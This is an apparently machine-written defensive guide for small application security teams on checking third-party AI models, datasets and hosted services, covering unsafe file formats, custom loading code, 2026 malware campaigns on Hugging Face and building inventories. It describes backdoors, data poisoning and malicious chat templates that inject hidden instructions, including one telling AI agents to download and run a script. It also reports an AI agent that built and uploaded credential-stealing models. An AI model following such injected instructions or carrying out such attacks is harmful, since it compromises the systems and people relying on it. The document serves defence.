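# How small application security teams can check third-party AI models and datasets

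## What is a third-party AI component, and who has to check it?

A third-party AI component is a model, dataset, adapter or hosted AI service that one organisation makes and another uses in its own software. Few companies train a large model from scratch. Most adapt a model that someone else has trained, or pay a supplier to run one for them, much as programmers build software with other people's code libraries. Application security teams check those libraries, and they usually get the job of checking the models and datasets too.

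The job is now common. *The State Of Application Security, 2025* (2025), from the analyst firm Forrester, lists embedded models and calls to external language models among the parts of a modern application, alongside open-source libraries and containers. In Forrester's 2024 data, 33% of business and technology professionals said that their organisation used generative AI in production applications. By January 2026, 70% of organisations had some AI component in production, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between the figures overstates the growth. The Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 902 IT and security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Known vulnerabilities behind most application security incidents*. Miggo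 Security, which sells protection for running applications, commissioned the survey.

### An example application

Suppose a retailer builds an application to handle customers' emails. A small model on the retailer's own servers sorts each email by topic and urgency. The developers downloaded this model from Hugging Face, a model hub (a public site that offers models and datasets for download). It is an open model, meaning its maker publishes the files. The developers then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on a public dataset of customer complaints. For emails in Spanish, they added an adapter, a small add-on that another user of the hub had published. When an email needs a written answer, the application sends the text to a larger hosted model, which runs on its supplier's servers and returns a draft reply.

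When the sorting model starts up, a program called a serving framework reads the model's configuration, builds an empty network of the right shape and fills it with the model weights, the numbers learned in training. If the model has an unusual design, the framework may also run code that came with the download. The framework then loads the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers that the model can process, and finally the adapter. All of these parts come from outside the retailer.

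| Part | What it is | Does the team hold the files? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training, often many gigabytes of them | Yes |
| Configuration | A short text file that gives the number and size of the network's layers, and can point to custom code | Yes |
| Custom loading code | Python code from the model's publisher, for designs that standard libraries lack | Yes, though some libraries fetch it only when the model loads |
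| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules for cutting text into numbered pieces | Yes |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves | Yes |
| Dataset | The complaints, with their labels, from which the model learned the retailer's task | Yes, if the team kept the copy it trained on |
| Serving framework | Ordinary software that loads the model and answers requests | Yes, as a normal software package |
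| Hosted service | The larger model and everything around it on the supplier's servers | No. The team has a client library, a model name and the replies |

An adapter deserves more suspicion than its size suggests, because a file small enough to be mistaken for a settings file can change the model's answers throughout. The most common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the main model's weights as they are and adds a correction to some of them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536 numbers for that matrix, 256 times fewer.

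Files in Pickle, a Python format still common for models, can run code when a program loads them. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and descriptive data, with no instructions to execute. A model scanner checks a model file for signs of malicious code, either by inspecting the file or by monitoring it as it loads. A false positive occurs when the scanner flags a harmless file as dangerous.

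Even with the files, a team cannot review a model the way it would review a code library, because nobody can read a few billion weights and say what the model will do. An attacker can plant examples in training data to change what a model learns, which is called data poisoning. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase in an email. The retailer's sorting model could pass every ordinary test and still mark any message with that phrase as harmless. A team therefore also wants provenance, which is evidence of who made a component, what it was made from, and whether it has changed since.

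### The team and its two processes

An application security team looks for weaknesses in the software its organisation builds and gets them fixed. Its members review designs, run scanners, test finished applications and advise developers, who normally write the fixes. DevSecOps is the practice of adding these checks to the automated pipeline developers use to build, test and release software, so that the checks run on each code change. *Exploring the Shift*, a paper on how organisations set up this work, calls the specialists a "software security group". They may sit in one central office or be spread across engineering departments. Some organisations add what the paper calls a satellite, a wider circle of interested developers, architects and testers.

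An application security team does not always choose its own tools. Forrester found that 62% of security decision-makers for application security say the development team makes the final decision on buying these tools. A security team that wants a model scanner may therefore have to persuade the developers first.

Software composition analysis (SCA) is the first process that a team can extend to AI. An SCA tool checks the application's record of the outside packages it uses, or the finished build, against a database of known vulnerabilities and licences. It then lists each package with its version, licence and known vulnerabilities. Most of the listed vulnerabilities have a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability in a named product. The tool mainly matches names and versions, so it works well for the retailer's serving framework but poorly for its model weights.

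Developers choose only some of the packages on the list, and each one they choose may bring in dozens of others (Woolwine, 2026, *AI is Changing Vulnerability Discovery*). Woolwine is a product security director at the security vendor Rapid7.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Many SCA tools can generate one from the source code or the finished build. Each entry typically gives the component's name, version and supplier, and its relation to the other components. An AI bill of materials also covers models, datasets and how their makers produced them. Forrester lists several rules behind the spread of SBOMs: US federal agencies can ask software makers for one, the US Food and Drug Administration requires one with medical device submissions, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to generate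 one.

A list can be accurate and still out of date. Woolwine distinguishes what the source code declares, what the build contains and what runs in production, and notes that the three diverge over time. In the retailer's case, a developer could replace the sorting model in the source code while the old one keeps running on the servers for weeks.

The other process is third-party risk management, by which an organisation vets its suppliers. The inputs are a supplier's answers to a questionnaire, evidence such as audit reports and test summaries, the draft contract, and a description of the data the supplier will handle. The output is a decision to approve, approve with conditions or refuse, along with contract terms and a date for the next review. The retailer needs this process as well as SCA, which examines artefacts rather than the companies that supply them. The retailer can run tools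 on the downloaded sorting model, but for the hosted model it depends mostly on what the supplier will disclose and promise.

Some evidence suggests that organisations prefer to extend their current security processes to cover AI. Black Duck, which sells SCA tools, publishes the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a recurring study of software security programmes based on interviews and evidence from participating organisations. The sixteenth edition covers more than 100 organisations. The leading ones were adding AI to their existing design review, policy and risk assessment rather than treating it as a separate field. They were also using SBOMs to assess third-party risk and respond faster to new vulnerabilities. The study did not test whether this approach catches more bad components than a separate AI programme would.

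### How stretched the teams are

PentesterLab's *AppSec Ratio* repeats a common rule of thumb of one application security engineer for every 100 developers. The tenth BSIMM study, in 2019, found an average of one specialist for every 73 developers and about 13 specialists per group, according to Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019).

More recent figures show more security professionals per developer, but they probably include the satellite of part-time helpers, which would make them a poor guide to the number of full-time specialists. For the fifteenth edition, Synopsys reports 11,100 security professionals, 270,000 developers and roughly 96,000 applications in 121 organisations. That is one professional for every 24 developers, and between eight and nine applications per professional. It is also an average of 92 security professionals per organisation, seven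 times the average group size in 2019, and hiring alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The participating organisations also all have a software security programme, which a small company may not.

iTnews' *State of Security 2026* reports that at Monash University in Australia, the application security lead and his colleagues support more than 40 development teams, whose members range from experienced engineers to undergraduates.

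Job adverts give a rough idea of hiring trends. *What 5,197 Job Postings Reveal About AppSec Hiring*, an analysis by the security vendor Pixee, found about two advertised application security roles per 1,000 engineers at large enterprises and about eight at mid-sized companies. Four in five of the job descriptions did not mention AI. In the United States, adverts for cybersecurity jobs of all kinds fell by 26.4% in the first nine months of 2026, to 235,786, according to the *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) from the staffing firm CyberSN. A fall in adverts can mean fewer new posts or fewer people leaving old ones. Neither set of figures is a reason to expect extra staff for model checks.

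ISC2 (2025), a membership body that certifies security professionals, ran the largest survey of people already working in security, questioning 16,029 of them in May and June 2025. A third said their organisation lacked the resources to staff its teams adequately, and 47% felt overwhelmed by the workload. A team that has to check models needs skills in both AI and application security. AI was the skill most often in demand, at 41%, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge* (2025) gives the ISC2 figure for application security as 28%.

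SANS Institute, a training company, and its certification arm, GIAC, ran a smaller survey of 947 people, more than half of them in North America and most in leadership posts. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 60% thought having the wrong skills was a bigger problem than having too few staff, and 40% thought the reverse. ISC2 also concludes that skills now matter more than headcount. Both organisations earn money from courses or certificates, so the conclusion suits them, and the SANS figures partly undercut it. Workload and understaffing was the most common cause of rising stress, at 46%, and 60% of respondents named lack of time due to workload as the greatest barrier to training, so heavy workloads can themselves cause skills shortages.

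Application security teams spend much of their time on triage, which means sorting scanner findings into real problems and noise. *The 2026 State of AI-Era AppSec* (O'Neal, 2026) describes a survey of more than 250 people involved in application security. StackHawk, a testing vendor that sells a product meant to cut triage, commissioned the survey in December 2025. Half of the respondents said their teams spend at least 40% of their time on triage, which in a team of four is the full working week of 1.6 people. Alert fatigue was a moderate to critical problem for 71%. Only 56% used SCA, while 77% were building AI components into applications, so at least a fifth were adding AI without the process that would be easiest to extend to it. The smallest teams are poorly represented in these results, because 84% of the teams had four or more members.

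Cloud Security Alliance's *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger sample. When asked about their biggest challenge in investigating security problems in production, 54% of respondents named telling real threats from harmless findings, while only 4% named staffing or skills. This does not contradict ISC2, because the Alliance asked about the hardest part of an investigation, not whether the team was big enough. False positives are therefore a concern for anyone choosing a model scanner, since each one adds to the work that teams already find hardest.

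The same survey shows that known flaws often cause incidents, but its backlog figures are weak evidence for any particular deadline for fixing them. Only 9% of organisations fix critical or high-severity flaws in production within 24 hours, while 39% take one to three days and 35% take four to seven. The Alliance links slower fixing to more incidents, but the rate falls before it rises. The share of organisations that had an incident through a known vulnerability was 77% in the fastest group, 64% in the one-to-three-day group and 97% in the four-to-seven-day group. The fastest group also contains only about 80 organisations.

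Meanwhile the number of published vulnerabilities has more than doubled. According to figures from Google's threat intelligence group, reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*, disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. In late September experts still projected 96,000 new CVEs for the whole year. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the vulnerability data company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 in all of 2025. CVE.ICU's own total for 2026 was 97,664 the next morning. On either count, the average has risen from about 130 new entries a day in 2025 to more than 300.

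VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's Glasswing, a prominent programme of this kind, accounts for only 442 of the year's CVEs, or about 0.5%. The rest of the AI-assisted finds come from many separate researchers and companies. Checkmarx, another security vendor, commissioned a survey of 2,350 developers, security chiefs and application security managers, and 70% of them report finding more vulnerabilities (*Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI*).

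Most of these entries will never matter to a given team. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady share of published CVEs, about 1.4%, and counts 1,363 exploited so far in 2026. Google's researchers counted only 141 from January to August, so definitions of "exploited" clearly vary a lot. But teams have less time to react, as the median gap between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, by VulnCheck's count. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal bodies to set deadlines by four questions: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. A small company can use the same questions to clear some of its queue. They help less with a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model, which will usually have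 no CVE.

### Three kinds of access

What a team can check depends on how it gets the AI, and there are three cases.

The team has the files for the retailer's sorting model, so it can compute a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and reject any copy whose hash does not match. It can run a model scanner, load the model on an isolated machine and test it on as many emails as it likes. It can also keep the same version for years, so a test result from March still applies in October. All this takes staff time, and the tests may still miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody thinks to try.

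With the hosted model that drafts replies, the team can do little more than send text and study the output, because it has no file to scan or hash. The supplier may also change the model without changing its name, which leaves the team with test results for a model that is no longer running. The useful tools are mostly those of third-party risk management, such as questions about training data and security, and a contract clause that requires notice of changes. An open model can pose a similar problem. If the retailer paid a cloud company to run the sorting model, the team could still inspect the published files, but it could not easily confirm that the cloud company was running only those files.

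The last case is AI inside a product that the organisation has bought. Suppose the retailer's finance department subscribes to an expenses system, and an update adds an assistant that reads receipts. The security team may not know the assistant exists, let alone which model it uses, and can test the model only through the product's screens. Software installed on the retailer's own machines might include model files that the team could find and scan, but an online subscription provides no files to scan. The maker of the expenses system may be calling another company's hosted model, in which case the retailer has to put its questions to a supplier that has never had the model's files either.

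## What can go wrong when a team downloads and loads a model?

A team that downloads a model can inspect its files, but those files come from a stranger, and some can run code as soon as a program loads them. That code gets the same access as the program. On the retailer's servers, that could include customers' emails, database passwords and the keys to a cloud account. This can happen before the model sorts any emails, so a team that starts by testing the model's answers has already taken the risk.

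### Why loading a pickle file runs code

A program saves a trained model by turning the objects in its memory into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization, and loads the model by reversing the process. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning pickle models, divides file formats into data-based and code-based. A data-based format such as safetensors accepts only certain kinds of data in a fixed layout. A code-based format such as pickle holds instructions for rebuilding objects, which makes it more flexible but also more dangerous.

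A pickle file is in effect a small program, and Python includes a simple interpreter that runs it. When PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, loads a model with no safety restrictions, the steps are roughly these:

1. PyTorch opens the file, which is usually a ZIP archive, and finds the pickle instructions inside.
2. The interpreter follows the instructions in order. Most of them produce simple values such as numbers, pieces of text and lists.
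3. Some instructions name a Python function. The interpreter imports the module that contains it.
4. Another instruction calls the function with the values produced so far. In an honest file, the function typically rebuilds one block of weights from numbers stored elsewhere in the archive.
5. The interpreter repeats this for each block and returns the finished model.

Steps 3 and 4 are dangerous because the interpreter will import and call any function the file names. An attacker can name one that runs operating system commands. The file can then build genuine weights, so the model works normally and nobody suspects anything.

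A team therefore needs to inspect a suspicious pickle with a tool that reads its instructions without running them, rather than by loading the file as usual. PyTorch 2.6 and later block most function calls by default, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes other libraries that use plain pickle with no restrictions.

An attack can consist of one small file, as a case from March 2026 shows. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by a security researcher (halaali198, 2026), describes a repository (the folder of files that a publisher puts on a hub) that posed as Qwen2, a family of open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The repository held no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. It was downloaded 108 times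 in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not yet run. Checking the file size would have exposed the fake, because even the smallest Qwen2 model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

### What other formats can hold and run

| Format | What a file can hold | What can run |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (often .pt, .pth, .bin or .pkl) | Almost any Python object, including weights | Any Python function that the loading program can import, unless the library restricts the choice |
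| Keras (.keras, and the older .h5) | The network's design, its weights and training settings, and sometimes compiled Python code | The compiled code, if someone turns off the safety setting or uses an old version of Keras |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of mathematical operations | The operations in the graph. Custom operations need a library that the team installs separately |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, the tokenizer and a chat template | The chat template, which is a short program for arranging text |
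| Safetensors | Weights and brief descriptive text | Nothing in the file |

Keras, another library for building neural networks, falls between the two groups. Its files are mostly data, but a developer can add a Lambda layer, which places a custom Python function inside the network. Keras saves that function as compiled code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* explains that this code runs during loading if someone has turned off the `safe_mode` setting. Keras 3 shows a warning when it loads an older .h5 file, and *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) names Lambda layers as a source of vulnerabilities in those files.

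Safetensors is the most restrictive format in the table, and loading a safetensors file takes very few operations. Hugging Face released it in September 2022, mainly for security. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle models safely, notes that independent security audits have since examined it. ONNX is instead meant to let a model trained with one library run in another.

GGUF, introduced in August 2023, is a popular file format for running language models on ordinary computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. A GGUF file contains a header, metadata and then the weights. The header and metadata determine where the weights end, and loading programs ignore anything after that point. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that an attacker can therefore attach a whole program to the end of the file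 without affecting the model. The safetensors loader rejects a file with extra bytes at the end.

A file's extension doesn't reliably show whether the file is risky to load, since a .bin file may or may not be a pickle. Even with a data-based format, safety depends on the program that reads the file, and researchers have found exploits against formats advertised as safe.

### Custom code

Loading a model from a repository with safetensors weights can still run code, because the repository may also contain the publisher's own Python code for an unusual design. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that without this code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open model whose repository includes a Python configuration file.

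In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether loading a model can run Python code from its repository. When a developer loads a model by name, the library first downloads a configuration file, `config.json`. Its `auto_map` entry can point to Python files in the repository. If `trust_remote_code` is on, the library downloads and imports those files, and importing a Python file runs it. This happens before the weights load, so a reviewer who checks only the weights misses this code.

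The setting is off by default. If a model needs custom code, the library stops with an error that includes instructions for turning the setting on, and a developer in a hurry may follow them. Serving tools can also turn it on themselves, so leaving it off in one script does not ensure that it is off across the whole application.

Many developers misunderstand the setting. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions and found developers who thought it only allowed the library to read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with pinning, which means fixing the exact version of a model to download. Turning the setting off does not fully protect a team either, because bugs can bypass it. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes one such bug in Transformers, and Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code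 Safeguard* (2026) describes three in Diffusers, a sister library.

### Chat templates

A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with markers that show who is speaking. The chat template is a short program that produces this text, and the serving software runs it before every reply. Publishers write the template in Jinja, a language for filling in text templates. GGUF files store it in their metadata. Other formats usually store it in a separate file, so a team that allows only safetensors still has templates to check.

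A malicious template can try to break out of the template engine and run commands on the machine, but this often fails. Düzgün notes that C++ programs such as llama.cpp use a restricted engine with no Python behind it, and Transformers also isolates its templates. But some Python servers use plain Jinja without that protection.

The template can also do harm just by adding instructions to the conversation that the user never sees. If the retailer ran its own model to draft replies, a malicious template could add an instruction to include a fraudulent link whenever a customer asked about a refund, even though the weights were identical to the original publisher's. Fogel and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Düzgün reports that they tested it on 18 models and four serving programs, including versions of the attack that stayed dormant until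 a trigger phrase appeared. The attacker needs only ordinary file-editing tools and no access to the model's training.

Templates are readable, so a reviewer can compare one line by line with the original publisher's version. Reviewers can't find a backdoor in the weights this way.

### How common custom code is

Siddiq and colleagues also measured how many models come with custom code. From a list of 15 model hubs, they chose five that give public access to their repositories and allow custom code. They collected every repository's file list and looked for a custom-code tag or a Python file with a name that loading libraries recognise.

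| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | about 69,000 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | about 193,000 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | about 2.1 million |

The figure for OpenMMLab follows from the method, since the researchers included every repository there. On the larger hubs, a file with a matching name may not run, so the researchers traced which code a loading library could reach from its usual starting points. Of 128,487 Python files, 67,009 could run during loading. The tracing may miss code that a program assembles as it runs, a common way to hide malware.

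More than 98% of Hugging Face repositories had no custom code by this measure, so a workable rule for a small team is to leave `trust_remote_code` off and review the exceptions one at a time. Teams may encounter custom code more than 1.74% of the time, because the study counted repositories rather than downloads, and a popular new model is more likely than most to have an unusual design. The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code also rose, from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

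The researchers ran four code-checking tools on the files that could run. On Hugging Face, Bandit flagged 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, and the other three tools each flagged between 4.6% and 7.0%. These flags are weak evidence of danger. About 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which are ordinary self-checks in Python code. One type of alert made up 98% of the findings from CodeQL, a more thorough tool. YARA, the only one of the four designed to find malware, mostly matched a signature for a 3D graphics format.

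Semgrep's results matter more to a team that relies on safetensors, because a repository can offer safe weights and still use pickle in its custom code. Of the weaknesses Semgrep classified on Hugging Face, 65% were code that loads untrusted data unsafely, often through pickle.

Siddiq and colleagues tried three model scanners (PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) and the antivirus program ClamAV, and none flagged anything in the code that could run during loading. The model scanners mainly inspect model files rather than the Python code stored alongside them. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning of uploads. None of the hubs fully isolated custom code, so the team that loads the model has to do that itself.

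### Attacks on Hugging Face users in 2026

Some attackers rely only on a convincing name. In May the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The malware was in a Python script that users had to run themselves, and it stole information from Windows computers. A scan of the weights would not have exposed the fake, but a team could have caught it by checking the publisher's name against OpenAI's own account.

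#### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

A campaign that began in September relied on `trust_remote_code`. The security company Pluto Security found that seven accounts had published 31 malicious repositories, most of them posing as small Qwen2 test models (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The attacker targeted people who use the serving tools Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics processors, which are valuable for mining cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

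The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever someone stopped it, and removed other miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell. A later version could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many teams run their models, and take over the host server.

By 28 October, that repository had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. The number of infected servers is unknown, because one server can download a model many times and not every downloaded model is loaded. Pluto Security estimated the attacker's main earnings at about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

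Hugging Face's automatic checks, which include scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but missed the harmful behaviour of the Python code. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off would have blocked the attack. The request for custom code was a warning sign, because Transformers already supports Qwen2. A reviewer could also have noticed that the most popular upload contained no model weights.

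Pluto Security discovered the campaign's first wave through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the related accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. A team that blocked only the names in a published warning would have missed them. Anyone who loaded one of these models should also replace the passwords and keys the server could reach, since deleting the miner may leave a backdoor.

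#### Credential stealers published by an AI agent

On 24 November, JFrog found malicious models on Hugging Face that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent, ARTEX, carries out cyberattacks using a language model, in this case GPT-5.4. Ofonagoro's *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (2026) covers an earlier case, in which the security company Check Point found that criminals had used ARTEX to steal credentials and signing certificates. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent in the Hugging Face campaign.

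The first model was disguised as a version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. Its configuration file used `auto_map` to point to malicious Python code, two pickle files carried the same code, and its chat template was written to escape from the template engine. The code collected passwords and keys from the server's environment, along with any token that gave access to Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. It then sent them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. Many companies allow traffic to Hugging Face, so the theft could look like normal use.

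The agent itself was the first affected, when it tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. The code published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. Five hours later, the same account released a fake Mistral model with no weights and no pickle files. It seemed to target one model-serving platform, and Hugging Face showed no warning for the model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the campaign that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

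To block the first model, a team had to leave `trust_remote_code` off, use PyTorch 2.6 or later with its default protection, and run templates in an isolated engine, because any one of the three routes was enough for the attack. A pickle scanner could have caught the first model but not the second, which relied on custom code. In either case, a network rule that lets servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it would have stopped the stolen data from leaving through Hugging Face.

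#### Five GGUF models with hidden instructions

Three days later, Malspark, the security project for which Düzgün writes, reported five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), Düzgün had scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 held GGUF files. The scan looked for harmful templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so the count of five does not cover all malicious models on the hub. The title of Malspark's report refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but Malspark acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

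An account named Mir2k published two of the models, with 1,946 downloads. Both were "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. Each had a Windows program attached after the weights. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. One copy was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

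Loading the files did nothing harmful. The attacker uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates made the model begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract and start the hidden program. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November received the program but not the template that produced the command.

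The other three models came from an account named timdedid and targeted AI agents. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. Only an agent with permission to run commands could do this. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that these models had 482 downloads and that nobody recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown.

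Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on any of the live files. Comparing each file's actual length with the length its header and metadata imply would have exposed both Mir2k models from the first day. A template review would have caught the timdedid models but found nothing wrong with the Mir2k models until 26 November. A team that reviews a template once therefore needs to either keep that exact version or repeat the review after every update. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for both problems without running the model.

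Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available in Ollama's model library. It had a different name and 173 downloads, but its hash matched the malicious original. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so a company can act on a warning about a malicious model only if it knows which models its developers have and where they keep them.

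## How can a team find out which models and datasets it uses?

A team can build an inventory of its models and datasets from its source code, container images, download caches, network logs and invoices. None of these sources is complete. The code shows which models the developers requested, but the downloaded files are on the servers, and invoices list paid services that don't appear in the company's own code. The team then records its findings in a structured list that it can search when someone publishes a warning about a malicious model.

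### Searching the code

Source code is the easiest place to start, because an application security team normally has access to it. In a Python project, most AI components leave at least one of these traces:

- a call that loads a model or dataset, such as `from_pretrained`, `snapshot_download`, `torch.load` or `load_dataset`
- an import of a supplier's client library, such as `openai` or `anthropic`
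- a model name or a supplier's API key in a settings file
- a deployment file that starts a serving program and tells it which model to load

Searching the retailer's code for `from_pretrained` would probably find the sorting model and the Spanish adapter, and checking the imports would reveal the hosted model that drafts replies. The complaints dataset is harder to find because the application never loads it, and the developer who fine-tuned the model may have run the training script once on a laptop without saving the script to the company's code repository.

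Code search also misses model names that a program reads from a database or an environment variable at startup. The search finds the call that loads the model but not the model's name. It will also find old code that no longer runs, so someone has to check the results.

Several free tools automate the search. *ai-bom* scans a project folder and lists its AI components with a risk score for each. *AIROM* (2026), first released in July, looks for model names, calls to suppliers' services and weight files on disk. It gives the file and line number for each result, so a reviewer can quickly confirm or dismiss it. Cisco's *Know Your AI Stack* introduces another open-source scanner, whose analysis command always requires a language model. A company that does not let source code leave its network would have to run that model itself.

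The security vendor Snyk describes a similar command for Python, Java, JavaScript and Go projects in its *AI-BOM*. Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) reports results from more than 500 scans of customers' code in the last quarter of 2025. The scans found an average of 0.68 AI components per code repository, of which 0.24 were models, so a list of models alone would have left out almost two-thirds of the components.

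Snyk's scanner found no model in the code of 37% of customers, but in about half of those cases it found AI tools or frameworks. Snyk suggests that these customers were still building and had not deployed a model. Their programs may instead have read the model's name from settings that the scanner could not see.

Snyk also found that only 165 of the 360 customers with models had any dataset on record. Some of this gap may be unavoidable rather than a sign of poor record-keeping, because 57% of the models were proprietary ones such as GPT-4, whose training data no customer could have listed.

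### Looking at images and caches

A container image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run. Searching images shows what the company has built, which may differ from what the code declares. The team can look for common model file extensions (.safetensors, .gguf, .onnx, .pt, .bin) and unusually large files. Adapters are too small to stand out by size, but the most common adapter library saves a file called `adapter_config.json` next to the weights, so the team can find them by searching for that name.

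Snyk's bulk scanner covers only source code, while AIROM can also scan container images and running Kubernetes clusters.

Download caches often give the most precise information for the least effort. Hugging Face's libraries keep a cache on each machine, with one folder for each model or dataset repository. Each repository's folder contains another folder named after the exact version downloaded. Ollama and LM Studio have their own model folders, which a team has to search separately.

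A cache can contain models that someone downloaded but no application uses. People also clear caches to save disk space, and a container that downloads its model at startup may lose the files when it stops. If a developer copies a model file to another folder, the copy no longer has its repository name or version. The team can still compute the file's hash and compare it with the hashes that Hugging Face displays for large files.

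### Network logs and invoices

Network logs show which outside services the company's machines contact. If a production server connects to Hugging Face, some program is probably downloading models while it runs. A connection to OpenAI or Anthropic suggests that a program is using a hosted model. The traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary log identifies the supplier but not the model.

Logs won't show a model that was already inside a container image. They can also miss hosted models that the company reaches through its cloud provider, because those requests look much like other cloud traffic. The team can find those hosted models in the cloud provider's usage records.

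Invoices cover the whole company, including departments whose code the security team never sees. Suppliers' usage reports often break down spending by model and API key, which helps the team trace a charge to an application. But invoices leave out free downloads, free trials and anything an employee paid for personally. They also show little about AI inside other products. The retailer's invoice for its expenses system would look the same before and after the update that added the receipt assistant. The team has to ask the supplier about products like this.

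The most useful results are often mismatches, such as a charge on the retailer's invoices from an AI supplier that appears nowhere in the code. Someone may be using the service from a spreadsheet or a personal script, and the API key on the usage report is the best lead for finding them.

### Why a name is not enough

For each downloaded model, an inventory needs the repository name, the exact commit and a hash of each file. A commit is a saved state of the whole repository, with a 40-character identifier. A program that downloads a model by name alone normally gets the publisher's latest version, so two servers that downloaded the same model a week apart may hold different files.

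The 2026 attacks on Hugging Face users required different identifiers to detect. A repository name is enough to check for the fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency. For the Mir2k models, a company would have needed the commit or the file hash to tell whether it had the version with the malicious template. The hash also identified the renamed copy in Ollama's library.

A hash check can also miss a malicious model that someone has converted to another format, because the conversion changes every hash even though the new file may behave just as badly. So the inventory also needs to record each model's parent, the model it was made from.

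When a repository holds several versions of one model, the team also has to record the file name. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, gives the example of Qwen3-8B-GGUF, which offers the same model compressed to several sizes. The guide combines everything except the hash in a package URL, a standard form of software identifier. A shortened example for one Qwen3 file is `pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen3-8B-GGUF@7c41481#Qwen3-8B-Q4_K_M.gguf`, which gives the hub, publisher, repository, commit and file.

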